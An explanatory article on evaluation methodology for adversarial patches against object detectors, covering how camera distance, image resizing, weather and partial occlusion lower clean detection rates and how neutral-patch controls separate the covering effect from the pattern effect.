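# Camera distance and partial occlusion in object detection, and how to control for them when testing adversarial patches

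## Why a missed detection does not show that an attack worked

An object detector is a program, now almost always a neural network, that lists the objects in a photograph or video frame. Driver-assistance systems use detectors to find pedestrians and traffic signs, and surveillance systems use them to raise an alarm when someone comes into view. An adversarial patch is a printed pattern whose maker has repeatedly adjusted its pixels to lower the detector's scores until it misses the object carrying the patch. A patch defence is a change to the detector or its input images that is meant to keep detection working when a patch is in view.

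In the usual demonstration of an adversarial patch, a detector draws a box around a person standing in front of a camera, and the box disappears when the person holds up the patch. This does not by itself show that the patch's pattern fooled the detector, because detectors also miss people who are far away, behind parked cars or in bad light when nobody is attacking. Whatever its pattern, the patch is also a sheet of cardboard that covers part of the body. The pattern, the cardboard or the viewing conditions could have made the box disappear, and the output looks the same in each case. Telling these causes apart starts with defining what counts as a detection.

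### What counts as a detection

For each object, a detector returns a rectangular box, a class ("person", "car") and a confidence score between 0 and 1. It selects these boxes from a much larger set of candidates. Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, used a patch about 40 cm square to attack a popular detector called YOLOv2. They explain that YOLOv2 has one grid cell for every 32 × 32 pixels of the image and that each cell yields five candidate boxes, so a 640 × 640 image produces 2,000 candidates. Each candidate has an objectness score (how probable it is that the box contains any object at all) and a score for each class. A filter called non-maximum suppression then keeps the highest-scoring box among those that overlap and rejects the others. Wu, Lim and colleagues (2019) point out in *Making an Invisibility Cloak* that an attacker gains little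 by suppressing one candidate, because the filter will select a different one. To hide a person, the attacker has to suppress all the candidates over that person.

Most candidate detections have very low scores, and the operator discards those below a confidence threshold. A lower threshold keeps more real objects but also more false detections. There is no agreed threshold: Thys and colleagues reported results at 0.4, while *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness* (Liang, Luo and Yuan, 2026) used 0.5 for ordinary detectors and 0.3 for detectors that take class names as text. Whether an object counts as missed therefore depends on the threshold. A person whose score falls from 0.52 to 0.48 is missed at 0.5 but still detected at 0.4, and a score can change by that much without an attack.

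The box must also be in the right place. The standard measure is intersection over union (IoU), which is the area the reported box and the true box share, divided by the total area they cover together. Most studies require an IoU of at least 0.5. A box around only the upper 45% of a person has an IoU of 0.45 and counts as a miss, even though the detector found a person.

Recall is the share of real objects that have a matching box, and precision is the share of reported boxes that match a real object. Both depend on the confidence threshold. Oksuz, Cam and colleagues (2018), in *Localization Recall Precision (LRP)*, describe the usual solution, which is to plot precision against recall at many thresholds and take the area under the curve, called average precision (AP). AP doesn't require choosing a single threshold, which is why Wu and colleagues report it alongside success rates. But AP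 also falls when the detector produces extra or poorly fitting boxes. When Wu and colleagues tested shirts with adversarial patterns, AP dropped more than the success rates suggested, because the detector often split one person into several boxes. Recall is the better measure of whether the target was found, and with one known target per image it equals the detection rate.

The clean detection rate is the detection rate under a stated condition with no patch present. Thys and colleagues report a clean recall of 100% for YOLOv2, but they used YOLOv2 itself to draw the "true" boxes, so it could hardly miss any of them. The 100% therefore does not mean that YOLOv2 found every person in their photographs.

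### Pixels on target

Distance matters to a detector only through the image. The useful quantity is pixels on target: the height or area of the target in the image the detector receives, after any resizing. The pinhole model of a camera gives it in one line. Light from the top and the bottom of an object of height H, at distance Z, crosses at the pinhole and lands on the sensor, a focal length f behind it. The triangle in front of the pinhole and the triangle behind it have the same shape, so h/f = H/Z, or

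h = fH/Z

where h is the height of the image on the sensor. If f is in pixels, so is h. Dollár, Wojek and colleagues, in *Pedestrian Detection*, used this formula for a camera in a moving car. Its lens had a focal length of 7.5 mm and each sensor pixel was 7.5 µm wide, which makes f about 1,000 pixels.

Suppose f = 1,000 pixels, a person is 1.7 m tall, and a square patch is 0.3 m on each side. The software shrinks the image from 1,920 to 640 pixels wide before detection, which reduces every length in the image to a third.

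| Distance | Person, full image | Patch, full image | Person, resized | Patch, resized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 170 px | 30 px | 57 px | 10 px |
| 40 m | 42.5 px | 7.5 px | 14 px | 2.5 px |
| 80 m | 21 px | 3.8 px | 7 px | 1.3 px |

At 40 m the whole person, once the image is resized, is less than half as tall as one cell of YOLOv2's grid. Liang and colleagues design their patches as textures of 160 × 160 pixels, but at this distance such a patch would be only two or three pixels across. At 80 m it would cover roughly one pixel, which can show a colour but no pattern.

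The IoU rule alone also makes small targets more likely to count as missed. Dollár and colleagues found that a pedestrian's box is on average about 0.41 times as wide as it is high, so the resized person is 23 pixels wide at 10 m and about 6 at 40 m. If the detector places a box of exactly the right size two pixels too far to the left, the IoU is 0.84 at 10 m but only 0.49 at 40 m, where the person counts as missed.

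The resizing step is easy to overlook because it happens inside the software. Shrinking the image by a factor of three reduces the pixels on target as much as dividing the focal length by three, so a person at 10 m in the resized image is as tall as a person at 30 m in the original. Models also resize images to different sizes. Liang and colleagues gave their detectors images of 640 × 640 pixels and their vision-language models (systems that answer a written request with a box) images of 448 × 448, the native sizes for those models. Shrinking the 1,920-pixel frame to a width of 448 pixels instead of 640 reduces the height of the person at 40 m from 14 pixels to 10, with no change in distance and no attack.

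Distances in metres are not comparable across cameras, because a nearby object through a short lens can look the same size as a distant one through a long lens. *LAA3D* (2025), a benchmark for detecting low-flying aircraft, discusses this problem at length. It also affects standard collections of driving images. *Generalizing Monocular 3D Object Detection* (2025) gives focal lengths, divided by half the image height, of 3.82 for KITTI and 2.82 for nuScenes. If both sets of images were fed to a detector at the same height in pixels, a person 40 m away in nuScenes would appear as tall as a person 54 m away in KITTI. A claim that a patch "works up to 40 m" therefore means little without the focal length in pixels and details of any resizing.

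A target at distance Z, seen with focal length f, covers the same number of pixels as it would at distance Z′ = f′Z/f with focal length f′. *LAA3D* uses this rule to convert its training images to a common focal length. The rule corrects only for size, but cameras also differ in blur, noise, haze and compression, and rescaling distances does not remove those differences.

### A blank sheet in the same place

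A confound is a condition that changes the detection rate and differs between the things compared, so an experimenter can mistake its effect for the effect being tested. Comparing a person without a patch to a person with one is confounded because only one of them has cardboard over the chest. Experimenters can control for this by comparing the adversarial patch with a neutral one (white, grey, black or random noise) of the same size and in the same position.

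That gives three detection rates to measure under one condition, meaning the same distance, light, pose, camera, detector and threshold. Call them D(none), D(neutral) and D(adversarial). Two subtractions follow:

covering effect = D(none) − D(neutral)

pattern effect = D(neutral) − D(adversarial)

Most studies report neither. They report an attack success rate (ASR), the share of patched images or frames in which the target is not correctly detected. If every patched image counts, ASR is 1 − D(adversarial), and a little rearranging gives

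ASR = [1 − D(none)] + covering effect + pattern effect.

The attack success rate (ASR) includes objects the detector would have missed without a patch. Suppose that in 100 frames of a person at 80 m, the detector finds the person 25 times with no patch, 22 times with a grey patch and 20 times with the adversarial patch. The ASR is 80%. Of those 80 percentage points, 75 are misses that occur without a patch, 3 come from covering part of the person and 2 come from the adversarial pattern.

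In *Robust Assessment of Real-World Adversarial Examples*, Jefferson and Ortiz Marrero (2020) filmed a vase through a sheet of Plexiglas with two-inch patches stuck to it. In one arrangement, with the vase 20 inches behind the sheet under a halogen bulb, YOLOv2 detected the vase in 499 of 500 frames with no patch and in none with either of two adversarial patches, an attack success rate (ASR) of 100%. It also detected the vase in none of the frames with a square of plain white paper, so the pattern effect is zero. This is unsurprising because the camera stood 5 inches from the sheet, and from there a two-inch square blocks a region 10 inches across at the depth of the vase.

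The same subtraction can also show that a patch's pattern caused most of the missed detections. Thys and colleagues pasted their patches digitally onto photographs of pedestrians and measured a recall of 87.14% with random noise and 26.46% with their strongest patch. Covering part of the image therefore accounts for about 13 points of the lost recall, and the pattern for about 61. Their weakest patch left recall at 77.58%, a loss of about 22 points, but random noise alone would have caused about 13 of those.

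Wu and colleagues added a grey patch to their tests precisely to check for occlusion, and some of their figures are odder than their text lets on. In the Pascal VOC photographs, AP for horses was 84.5 with no patch and 27.9 with a patch trained to hide horses, which seems a clear success. With the grey patch it was 22.7. The horse patch hid horses less well than plain grey did. A patch trained on people brought the same figure down to 8.3, so patterns can matter for horses too, but nobody could have told the two cases apart from the drop against clean images alone. (AP is not a detection rate, so these differences are analogues of the two effects rather than the effects themselves.)

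The choice of neutral patch can change whether covering the person or the adversarial pattern appears to do more damage. On R50-FPN, another of the detectors that Wu and colleagues tested, AP for people was 82.2 with no patch, 59.8 with a random-noise control, 50.0 with a grey control and 21.5 with the patch trained against YOLOv2. Measured against the grey control, covering accounts for 32 points of the loss and the pattern for 29, whereas against random noise the figures are 22 and 38. Pavlitskaya, Hendl and colleagues (2022), in *Suppress with a Patch*, found no significant difference between white and other plain colours, but their patches did not have to lie on an object, so the colour of the control had less chance to matter.

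A neutral patch can also affect detection without covering any of the target. In *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (2021), some of the patches lay next to a car and hid no part of it. Random patterns in that position still lowered the detector's objectness scores for the cars, though by less than the optimised patterns did. Simulated weather lowered the scores with no patch at all. The covering effect is therefore best defined as the whole effect on the detection rate of an unoptimised object of the same size and in the same position, whether it hides the target or clutters the scene around it.

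Even with a control, success rates from different studies may not be comparable, because the studies count different things. Wu and colleagues call an attack a success only if no box is left on the person, and a partial success if a box covers less than half of the person. Under the definition of ASR above, both count as misses. Pavlitskaya and colleagues build the control into the rate itself. For each image, they divide the number of objects detected with the adversarial patch by the number detected with a white patch and subtract the result from one, then average over the images. Their best patch scored 73.5%. The strongest patch of Thys and colleagues also made YOLOv2 miss 73.5% of its targets, but that figure includes the covering effect. Measured against the noise patch, it is about 70%.

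In Pavlitskaya and colleagues' formula, an image scores zero rather than a negative number when the adversarial patch leaves more detections than the white one, which raises the average. Liang and colleagues instead calculate a conditional attack success rate (cASR), counting only the images in which the model still detects the person with a grey patch in place.

### Two kinds of occlusion

The occlusion level is the share of the target hidden from the camera, and it is hard to interpret unless the reader knows whether it is a share of the bounding box or of the body. The 1.7 m person above has a box about 0.7 m wide, so a 0.3 m patch hides 7.6% of the box area. It hides a larger share of the body, because the body does not fill the box. Liang and colleagues make each patch half as wide as the shorter side of the box, which hides about 10% of the box for a person of these proportions.

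Methods for annotating ordinary occlusion can fail on patches. Dollár and colleagues draw one box around the whole pedestrian and another around the visible part, then compute the hidden fraction from the two areas. That works for a person whose legs are behind a car. But a patch in the middle of the chest leaves the head, arms and feet visible, so the two boxes coincide and the computed occlusion is zero. For a patch, testers have to measure the covered area directly.

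Besides the patch covering part of its wearer, a parked car or a passer-by may cover part of both, which could help or hinder an attack. Less of the person is visible, which makes a miss more likely with or without a pattern, but less of the pattern is visible too, which should weaken its effect. *DePatch* (2024) treats this as a problem for the attacker. Patches tend to lose strength when partly covered, so the method trains them with pieces missing and then tests them at several occlusion levels. When measuring an attack, the neutral patch has to be behind the same obstacle as the adversarial one, because comparison with an unobstructed control would attribute the obstacle's effect to the pattern.

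### Distance acts on the target and on the patch

When the camera moves away from a person wearing a patch, the patch and the person shrink in proportion, so the occlusion level stays the same. The 0.3 m patch covers 7.6% of the box at both 10 m and 80 m. (In the vase experiment, by contrast, the patch stayed in place while the vase moved away behind it, so the patch hid more and more of the vase.) Distance does reduce the number of pixels on both the person and the patch, and this has opposing effects on ASR. Having fewer pixels on the person lowers the clean detection rate, which raises ASR, while having fewer on the patch blurs the pattern towards its average colour, which gradually turns it into a neutral patch and lowers ASR.

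The two can cancel. In the invented example, the person at 80 m gave rates of 25, 22 and 20% and an ASR of 80%. If the same person at 10 m gives rates of 98, 90 and 20%, the ASR is again 80%, but the pattern effect is 70 points instead of 2. Someone who plotted ASR against distance would get a flat line and might well conclude that the patch is robust to distance, when its pattern has almost no effect at 80 m. Averaging ASR over all distances would also hide this, and would reveal little about the system-critical range, the distances at which a missed detection changes what the vehicle does.

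*Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) tested patches on cut-outs of people photographed from increasing distances. Detection generally fell with distance both with no patch and with a random patch, and the effect of the trained patches generally shrank as well. In a number of cases, however, attack performance spiked at some distance, which the paper attributes to other factors, such as losses in the imaging process and ambient light. Because such spikes can occur, testing at one or two distances is not enough to establish a trend.

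In *DOEPatch* (2023), distance weakened the patches more than it weakened detection. The paper tested each patch on 100 images in each of three distance ranges. The two best patches reached attack success rates (ASR) of 53% and 44% at 2 to 4 m, but no patch had any effect on detection at 8 to 10 m. The people were evidently still easy to detect at that range, while the patches, also more blurred in the image, had become too small to interfere.

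A printed patch can also differ in scale from its digital version. *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (2022) describes patches that worked when pasted into overhead images but failed when printed and filmed from a drone above a Jeep. Each pixel in the digital images covered 0.3 m of ground, so the 160-pixel-wide patch corresponds to a printed square 48 m on a side. The paper gives scale as a plausible explanation for the failure.

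## Detection of pedestrians and vehicles by distance, without an attack

To measure how much a patch lowers detection at 40 m, a tester needs to know how often the detector finds an unpatched person at that distance. This clean detection rate falls with distance, but it also depends on image size, lighting and weather, so a rate measured with one camera may be of little use for a different camera or different conditions.

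### Pedestrians at up to 80 metres

Hao, Pei and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Impact of Image Quality and Distance of Objects*, measured how recall falls with distance in photographs from EuroCity Persons, a collection of street scenes taken from a moving vehicle in 31 European cities. The images are 1,920 × 1,024 pixels and are annotated with each person's distance. They sorted the pedestrians into eight 10 m bins, from 0 to 80 m, and computed the recall in each bin, once on the original images and once on smaller copies. Their detector was a variant of YOLOv5 that accepts images at their own size, so no hidden resizing affected the results.

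They chose a different confidence threshold for each image size, 0.36 for the originals and 0.23 for the copies, so that precision was 0.82 in both cases. This favours the copies: at 0.36 the detector would have found fewer of the pedestrians in them. (The paper attaches the 0.23 to images shrunk by a factor of two, but describes the results as coming from 720-line images, a factor of 1.42. One of the labels must be wrong.)

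Recall fell with distance at both resolutions, but more slowly at the higher one. The pinhole formula predicts this difference if recall depends only on the number of pixels on the target. Recall in the 720-line images would then equal recall 1.42 times as far away in the originals, so recall at 28 m would match recall at 40 m. This would compress the low-resolution curve along the distance axis, making it steeper than the high-resolution curve.

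Hao and colleagues also report a detection range, which they define as the farthest distance at which precision is 0.8 and recall is 0.77. It was 40 m with the original images and 10 m with the 720-line images. That is a much bigger loss than the squeezed curve predicts, since 40 m divided by 1.42 is 28 m. The definition may explain part of the gap. If recall in the smaller images were 0.78 in the first bin and 0.76 in the next two, the range would be 10 m, although the detector would be almost as good at 30 m. When the curve is nearly flat around the cut-off, a small change in recall can move the range by tens of metres.

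The detector also uses three scales for 720-line images and four for 1,024-line images, so the network changed along with the resolution. The change in scales probably matters less, because on the full-size EuroCity images an ordinary YOLO reached a mean average precision (mAP, the AP averaged over object classes) of 72.7% with three scales and 74.4% with four.

At a recall of 0.77, the detector misses 23% of pedestrians, so a patch test at the edge of this "reliable" range would measure an attack success rate (ASR) of about 23% even if the patch had no effect.

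Results in the farthest bins may also overstate the detector's performance. According to *The EuroCity Persons Dataset* (2018), annotators marked people smaller than 20 pixels as regions to ignore, and evaluations normally exclude such regions. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a 1.7 m adult is 20 pixels tall at 85 m and a 1.2 m child at 60 m, so the last two bins would contain adults but hardly any small children. Distant people in street photographs are probably also more likely to be occluded, and sorting by distance alone does not separate the effect of occlusion from that of size.

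### Resolution and compression

Shrinking an image makes its file smaller by reducing the number of pixels, whereas compressing it at full size keeps every pixel but stores the differences between them more coarsely. Hao and colleagues varied the two separately, using the BPG image format with a quantisation setting from 0 (finest) to 51 (coarsest).

Compression did not lower mAP until the files were about half their original size, at a compression setting of 16 for EuroCity and 24 to 28 for TJU, a second collection with larger photographs. Beyond 28 for EuroCity and 34 for TJU, mAP fell quickly. Shrinking the photographs did more harm than compressing them. Reducing the TJU photographs by a factor of four lowered mAP from 77.7% to 58.2%. For a given file size, compressing a large image was usually better than shrinking it, except when the files had to be very small.

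These compression figures average over near and far pedestrians, though. The distance test used no compressed images, and the authors only expect similar results up to a setting of 20. Compression removes fine detail, and a pedestrian 70 m away is little more than fine detail in the image, so detection in the far bins could drop well before the average does. Anyone who tests a patch on compressed video should measure this effect rather than assume it is harmless.

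### Metres or pixels

It is hard to tell from street photographs whether distance or an object's size in pixels causes the misses, because the two change together. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) separated them in *Mask R-CNN Based Object Detection for Intelligent Wireless Power Transfer*, a study of how a ceiling-mounted charger could find smartphones in a room. They took 100 photographs at each of four distances (120, 200, 250 and 350 cm) and saved every photograph at both 1,280 × 720 and 640 × 360 pixels. The two copies have the same distance, light, pose and background, but a phone 120 cm away is 124 × 62 pixels in the large copy and 62 × 31 in the small one.

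Average precision (AP) was higher in the large copies at three of the four distances. Each distance was the same in the large and small copies, so it cannot have directly caused the difference. At 350 cm, AP was 31.5% in the large copies, while the phones in the small copies were too small to detect.

The exception was at 200 cm, where the detector did slightly better on the small copies. In the large copies, it also labelled computer screens and mouse pads as phones. Such false detections lower AP even when the detector finds every phone, so the exception is consistent with too few pixels being the cause of missed phones.

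The paper does not say whether its detector scaled every input to a set size, as many detectors do. If it did, both copies of a phone covered the same number of pixels when they reached the network, and the small copy was only blurrier. The reported sizes are also inconsistent. A phone that is 124 pixels long at 120 cm should be about 43 pixels long at 350 cm, but the paper gives 28. This discrepancy casts doubt on the paper's rule that phones smaller than 30 × 15 pixels are undetectable.

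The photographs also allow a stricter test that Wu, Zhang and colleagues do not discuss. A phone at 250 cm in a large copy should be about 60 pixels long, nearly the same as a phone at 120 cm in a small copy. If the phone's size in pixels were the whole explanation, AP should be about equal in both.

Older driving studies also found that detection worsens with distance, but they don't settle whether the smaller size of objects in the image is the cause. In 2020, *Identification and Explanation of Challenging Conditions for Camera-Based Object Detection* found that recall on the nuScenes driving images decreased with distance, as the boxes got smaller. Adults were also roughly 10% more likely to be detected than children, which is consistent with an effect of size, although detectors may also have seen fewer children in training. In 2022, *Adopting the YOLOv4 Architecture for Low-Latency Multispectral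 Pedestrian Detection in Autonomous Driving* reported that average recall fell almost linearly with distance, by day and by night, and that none of its methods detected anyone beyond 28 m. But it calculated distances from the sizes of the pedestrians' boxes, so it could not separate the effect of distance from that of size in pixels.

### Newer detectors and small targets

Newer detectors still have this problem. For *MicroVision*, Rasch and Pai (2026) photographed streets and cycle paths in Gothenburg and trained YOLO11, RF-DETR (which uses the transformer architecture) and the older Faster R-CNN on the images. They grouped the results by the area of each target's box in the 1,920-pixel-wide image. The scores below are for pedestrians, averaged over IoU requirements from 0.5 to 0.95.

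| Detector | Small (under 96² px) | Medium | Large (288² px or more) |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11 | 0.442 | 0.645 | 0.769 |
| RF-DETR | 0.438 | 0.673 | 0.869 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.279 | 0.559 | 0.726 |

The first column, "small", covers almost the entire range of distances that matter for braking. A pedestrian's box with an area of 96² pixels is 150 pixels high if its width is 0.41 times its height. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a 1.7 m adult has that height at about 11 m, and everyone farther away counts as small. The software also shrank the images to 1,280 pixels wide (1,232 for RF-DETR) before detection, which reduced the 150 pixels to about 100.

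Part of the drop for small pedestrians comes from how detections are scored. When two people annotated the same images, their boxes had a mean IoU of 0.967 for large pedestrians but only 0.857 for small ones. If a match requires an IoU of 0.9 or 0.95, one annotator's box around a small pedestrian would often count as a miss against the other's, and a detector can hardly do better. For patch tests, recall at an IoU of 0.5 is a fairer measure of whether the detector found the person.

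Rasch and Pai took most of their images in daytime and in good weather, so these scores are close to a best case.

### Rain, fog and darkness

In *Perception Characteristics Distance*, Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2025) measured how detection changed with distance in bad weather on a test track in Virginia, where roadside towers produce artificial rain. A car's camera recorded a red sedan and a dummy pedestrian at distances from 4 to about 250 m. The team then ran five detectors on the images without retraining them.

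They scored each image by multiplying the box's IoU by its confidence. Their measure is the farthest distance at which the score exceeds a chosen quality level with more than a chosen probability. To estimate that probability, they fitted a smooth curve to the scores, estimated the spread around it separately for different stretches of road, and assumed a normal distribution. For example, if the mean score at some distance is 0.6 and the standard deviation is 0.2, the score exceeds a quality level of 0.5 about 69% of the time, so that distance qualifies if the required probability is 0.5 but not if it is 0.9. The table shows the farthest distance in metres, averaged over many combinations of quality level and probability, for the sedan and then the pedestrian.

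| Detector | Clear day | Rainy day | Rainy night | Rainy night, streetlights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deformable DETR | 105 / 25 | 57 / 19 | 4 / 5 | 5 / 4 |
| Grounding DINO | 93 / 22 | 87 / 13 | 30 / 14 | 34 / 10 |
| DyHead | 71 / 22 | 66 / 21 | 22 / 10 | 37 / 6 |
| YOLOX | 73 / 14 | 52 / 8 | 24 / 6 | 32 / 3 |
| GLIP | 60 / 27 | 43 / 35 | 37 / 24 | 34 / 14 |

Darkness reduced detection distance far more than rain did. For the sedan, rain in daylight reduced the distance by 7% to 45%, depending on the detector. Adding darkness to the rain cut the distance for Deformable DETR from 57 m to 4 m. Deformable DETR was the best of the five detectors for cars on a clear day and the worst on a rainy night, while GLIP went from last to first. A ranking of detectors from daytime images evidently does not hold at night.

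The sedan was detectable at several times the distance of the pedestrian. Height in pixels cannot explain the difference, because a sedan is shorter than an adult. But a sedan is also wider, and an error of a pixel or two reduces the IoU of a narrow box much more than that of a wide one.

Streetlights lengthened the distance for the sedan with four of the five detectors but shortened it for the pedestrian with all five, and it isn't clear why. GLIP unexpectedly did better on pedestrians in daytime rain than in clear weather. Sampling may have contributed, because the median pedestrian distance was 156 m in the rainy daytime images and 106 m in the clear ones, which probably left fewer close views in rain to fit the curve to. The dummy also wore a plastic poncho that had made it more visible in pilot tests. It wore the poncho in every run, so the conditions can still be compared, but the distances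 may be too long for an ordinary pedestrian. The tests did not include a clear night, so the effect of darkness without rain cannot be determined from the table.

In fog, distance affects detection directly, as well as by reducing the number of pixels an object covers. Under Koschmieder's formula, the usual one for fog, the contrast between an object and its background falls exponentially with distance. If contrast halves over 50 m, a quarter is left at 100 m. A lens with twice the focal length would make a person at 100 m appear as large as a person at 50 m, but it would not restore the contrast.

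Good measurements of detection in bad weather are scarce. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that Foggy Driving, a test set of real fog photographs, contains just 101 images, and that Foggy Cityscapes consists of clear photographs with computed fog. The paper investigates whether a separate confidence threshold for each kind of weather can recover the recall a detector loses. This matters for patch tests because some objects that a detector "misses" in bad weather may still have a box scoring slightly below the threshold. *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026) compared clear weather, fog, rain and night. In its example images, the detector still found the main vehicle types in fog. It found fewer vehicles in rain, and those it found were mostly nearby. It was least stable at night.

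Rain on the camera can make detection results vary from frame to frame. *A Cost-Effective and Climate-Resilient Air Pressure System for Rain Effect Reduction* (2026) evaluates an air-pressure device for cameras. It counts a test as successful if the detector finds the pedestrian in three consecutive frames, and it also computes the share of frames with a detection over ten seconds. The first criterion is much easier to meet. If frames were independent, a detector that found the pedestrian in only 30% of them would almost certainly do so three times in a row at some point in 300 frames.

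### A peak at 10 metres

Detection does not always get steadily worse with distance. In *PaniCar*, Feldman, Shams and colleagues (2025) studied whether flashing lights could help explain why Teslas on autopilot had crashed into parked emergency vehicles. They mounted emergency lights on a Ford Fiesta and filmed it from 3, 5, 10, 20 and 30 m, for 30 seconds with the lights off and 30 seconds with them on. The car filled 74% of the frame at 3 m, 7% at 10 m and 0.9% at 30 m.

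With the lights on, the average confidence of Faster R-CNN was highest at 10 m and lower at both shorter and longer distances. The lights saturated much of the image at close range, and at long range their glare hid the car, which by then was small. In the worst frames at both 3 m and 30 m, the detector missed the car entirely. The car covered fewer pixels as distance increased from 3 to 30 m, so pixel count cannot explain why confidence rose between 3 and 10 m.

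This shows a weakness in any measure that reports only the farthest distance with acceptable detection, including those of Hao and colleagues and Jiang and colleagues. A detector that works at 10 m but fails at 3 m would be assigned the same range as one that works at both.

In another test, Feldman and colleagues filmed the car from 5 m as daylight faded. With the emergency lights on, the lowest confidence of Faster R-CNN was 0.95 in the brightest video and 0.59 in complete darkness. With the lights off, confidence stayed high even in the dark, so darkness alone did not cause the drop. A car 5 m away is very large in the image, so this result does not contradict the short detection distances on the Virginia track.

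The confidence also rose and fell in time with the flashing lights. In footage from a Tesla's front camera, it stayed above 0.9 with the lights off and repeatedly dropped below 0.4 with them on. A single photograph at each distance could therefore have shown either a high or a low confidence.

### What makes a distance result reusable

To convert a result in metres into pixels on target, a reader needs the focal length in pixels, the original image size, any cropping, and the size of the image that the detector receives. Some systems also run the detector on overlapping parts of the picture, which Rasch and Pai suggest for small objects. This can leave more pixels on the target than shrinking the whole frame would, so the evaluator has to record it too. It is safest to measure the target's height in pixels at each distance as well, because the inconsistency in the smartphone experiment can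 be seen from its published sizes.

Size is only part of image quality. *Image quality and object detection performance* (2024) treats resolution, blur and noise as separate factors, so the evaluator should also record the compression setting, focus and exposure, with shutter speed and ISO (the camera's sensitivity setting) listed separately. A slower shutter and a higher ISO both brighten the image, but Feldman and colleagues found that under flashing lights the slower shutter made confidence scores less stable and the higher ISO made them more stable.

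Words like "rainy" and "night" are too vague to describe test conditions. A test report should give the light level at the target in lux and the positions of any lamps. For rain, it should give the measured rate and note whether there were drops on the lens, and for fog, the measured visibility. Jiang and colleagues give the rain rate as 64 mm per hour in the main text but as 20 and 40 mm per hour in the supplement.

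Detection results should be reported with the confidence threshold, the required IoU and the number of frames at each distance. With 20 frames in a distance bin, one extra miss lowers recall by five percentage points, which is more than many of the effects that patch tests are meant to measure.

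## Detection of partly hidden pedestrians, without an attack

In Caltech Pedestrian, a collection of videos filmed from a car, over 70% of the pedestrians are partly hidden in at least one frame. Detectors miss more people when less of the body is visible, so a clean detection rate should be reported with the occlusion level as well as the distance. *The Impact of Partial Occlusion on Pedestrian Detectability* (Gilroy, Mullins and colleagues, 2022) tested seven detectors on people ranging from fully visible to 99% hidden. Earlier test collections mostly sorted pedestrians into two or three groups, such as "partial" and "heavy".

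### What "partial" and "heavy" mean

| Collection | Low | Partial | Heavy |
|---|---|---|---|
| EuroCity Persons | under 40% | 40–80% | over 80% |
| CityPersons | – | under 35% | 35–75% |
| Caltech Pedestrian | – | 1–35% | 35–80% |
| Multispectral Pedestrian | – | up to 50% | over 50% |
| KITTI | "fully visible" | "partially occluded" | "difficult to see" |

A pedestrian who is 38% hidden counts as having low occlusion in EuroCity, partial occlusion in the Multispectral collection and heavy occlusion in CityPersons. The detection rates that two papers report for "heavily occluded" pedestrians may therefore refer to quite different amounts of occlusion.

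The groups are also too broad to show where detection fails. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (Feifel, Franke and colleagues, 2025) lists published miss rates on CityPersons, averaged over nine confidence thresholds. The CSP detector missed 7.3% of pedestrians who were at most 10% hidden, 10.4% of those 10–35% hidden and 49.3% of those more than 35% hidden. The last group ranges from people with hidden shins to people with only a hand showing, and CSP might find nearly everyone with hidden shins but nobody with only a hand showing.

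In street photographs, occlusion is also confounded with distance. *Occlusion for Free* (Onyenweaku, Adele and colleagues, 2026) reports that YOLOv8x, trained on KITTI, missed 3% of fully visible pedestrians, 10% of partly occluded ones and 27% of largely occluded ones. But the occluded pedestrians were on average 16.9 m away and the visible ones 13.2 m, which makes an occluded person's box about 22% shorter. That difference is probably too small to explain a ninefold increase in the miss rate, though it may account for some of it.

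### How to compute the hidden share

CityPersons calculates the hidden share of a pedestrian by comparing the areas of a whole-body box and a visible-part box, as Dollár and colleagues do. To make the whole-body box, an annotator draws a line from the top of the head to a point midway between the feet, guessing their positions if they are hidden, and software turns the line into a box whose width is 0.41 times its height. EuroCity's annotators estimate the hidden share by eye.

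Gilroy, Glavin and colleagues (2022), in *An Objective Method for Pedestrian Occlusion Level Classification*, tried to remove the guesswork. Their method has four steps:

1. A neural network locates 17 keypoints on the body (such as the nose, shoulders, knees and ankles) and gives each a visibility score.
2. The software keeps the keypoints that score above a threshold and lie inside the person's outline, which a second network, Mask R-CNN, has traced.
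3. A body part counts as visible if the keypoints that define it are visible. An upper leg, for example, needs both the hip and the knee.
4. Each part has a fixed share of the body's surface, adapted from a rule that doctors use to estimate the extent of burns. The head is 9%, the upper and lower torso 18% each, each half of an arm 4.5% and each half of a leg 9%. The shares of the visible parts are added up, and the rest of the body is hidden.

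The occlusion level this method gives rises in steps. If a parked car hides only a person's ankles, both lower legs count as hidden, which is 18% of the body. If it hides the knees too, the level rises to 36%, because the thighs now count as hidden even if they are visible. Like the two-box method, this method gives zero for a patch in the middle of the chest, which covers no keypoint.

To check the method, Gilroy and colleagues pasted obstacles over people in 200 images and counted how many of each person's pixels remained visible. Their occlusion levels followed the pixel counts more closely than those from the CityPersons method did. However, the pixel counts also came from Mask R-CNN, so the check was not fully independent.

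A simulator can give the exact share of a pedestrian that is visible. Onyenweaku and colleagues rendered street scenes twice in CARLA, a driving simulator, once with the occluding objects and once without them. The visible share is the number of a person's pixels in the first image divided by the number in the second, so no one has to estimate where hidden feet are.

### Seven detectors at ten occlusion levels

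The benchmark contains 820 people in 724 images, sorted into ten levels of occlusion, from 0–9% to 90–99% hidden, with at least 55 people in each. Some obstacles were in the original photographs and others were pasted in. Gilroy and colleagues assigned the levels with the keypoint method and checked difficult cases at very high occlusion by hand. All seven detectors had been trained on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs.

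A two-stage detector first proposes regions that may contain an object, then classifies each region with a second network. A single-stage detector skips the proposals and predicts boxes for the whole image at once. CenterNet instead detects the centre points of objects and predicts a box around each. The mAP scores below are averages over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95.

| Detector | Type | mAP, all levels | As more of the person is hidden |
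|---|---|---|---|
| CenterNet | centre points | 0.533 | highest mAP up to 80% hidden |
| SSDlite | single-stage | 0.464 | still finds most people at 60% hidden |
| SSD | single-stage | 0.412 | still finds most people at 60% hidden |
| Mask R-CNN | two-stage | 0.411 | highest mAP above 80% hidden |
| R-FCN | two-stage | 0.411 | higher mAP than SSD above 60% hidden |
| Faster R-CNN | two-stage | 0.398 | finds fewer people than Mask R-CNN above 40% hidden |
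| RetinaNet | single-stage | 0.361 | finds clearly fewer people from 30% hidden |

mAP declined as occlusion increased. The share of people found mostly held up until about half of the body was hidden, and then dropped.

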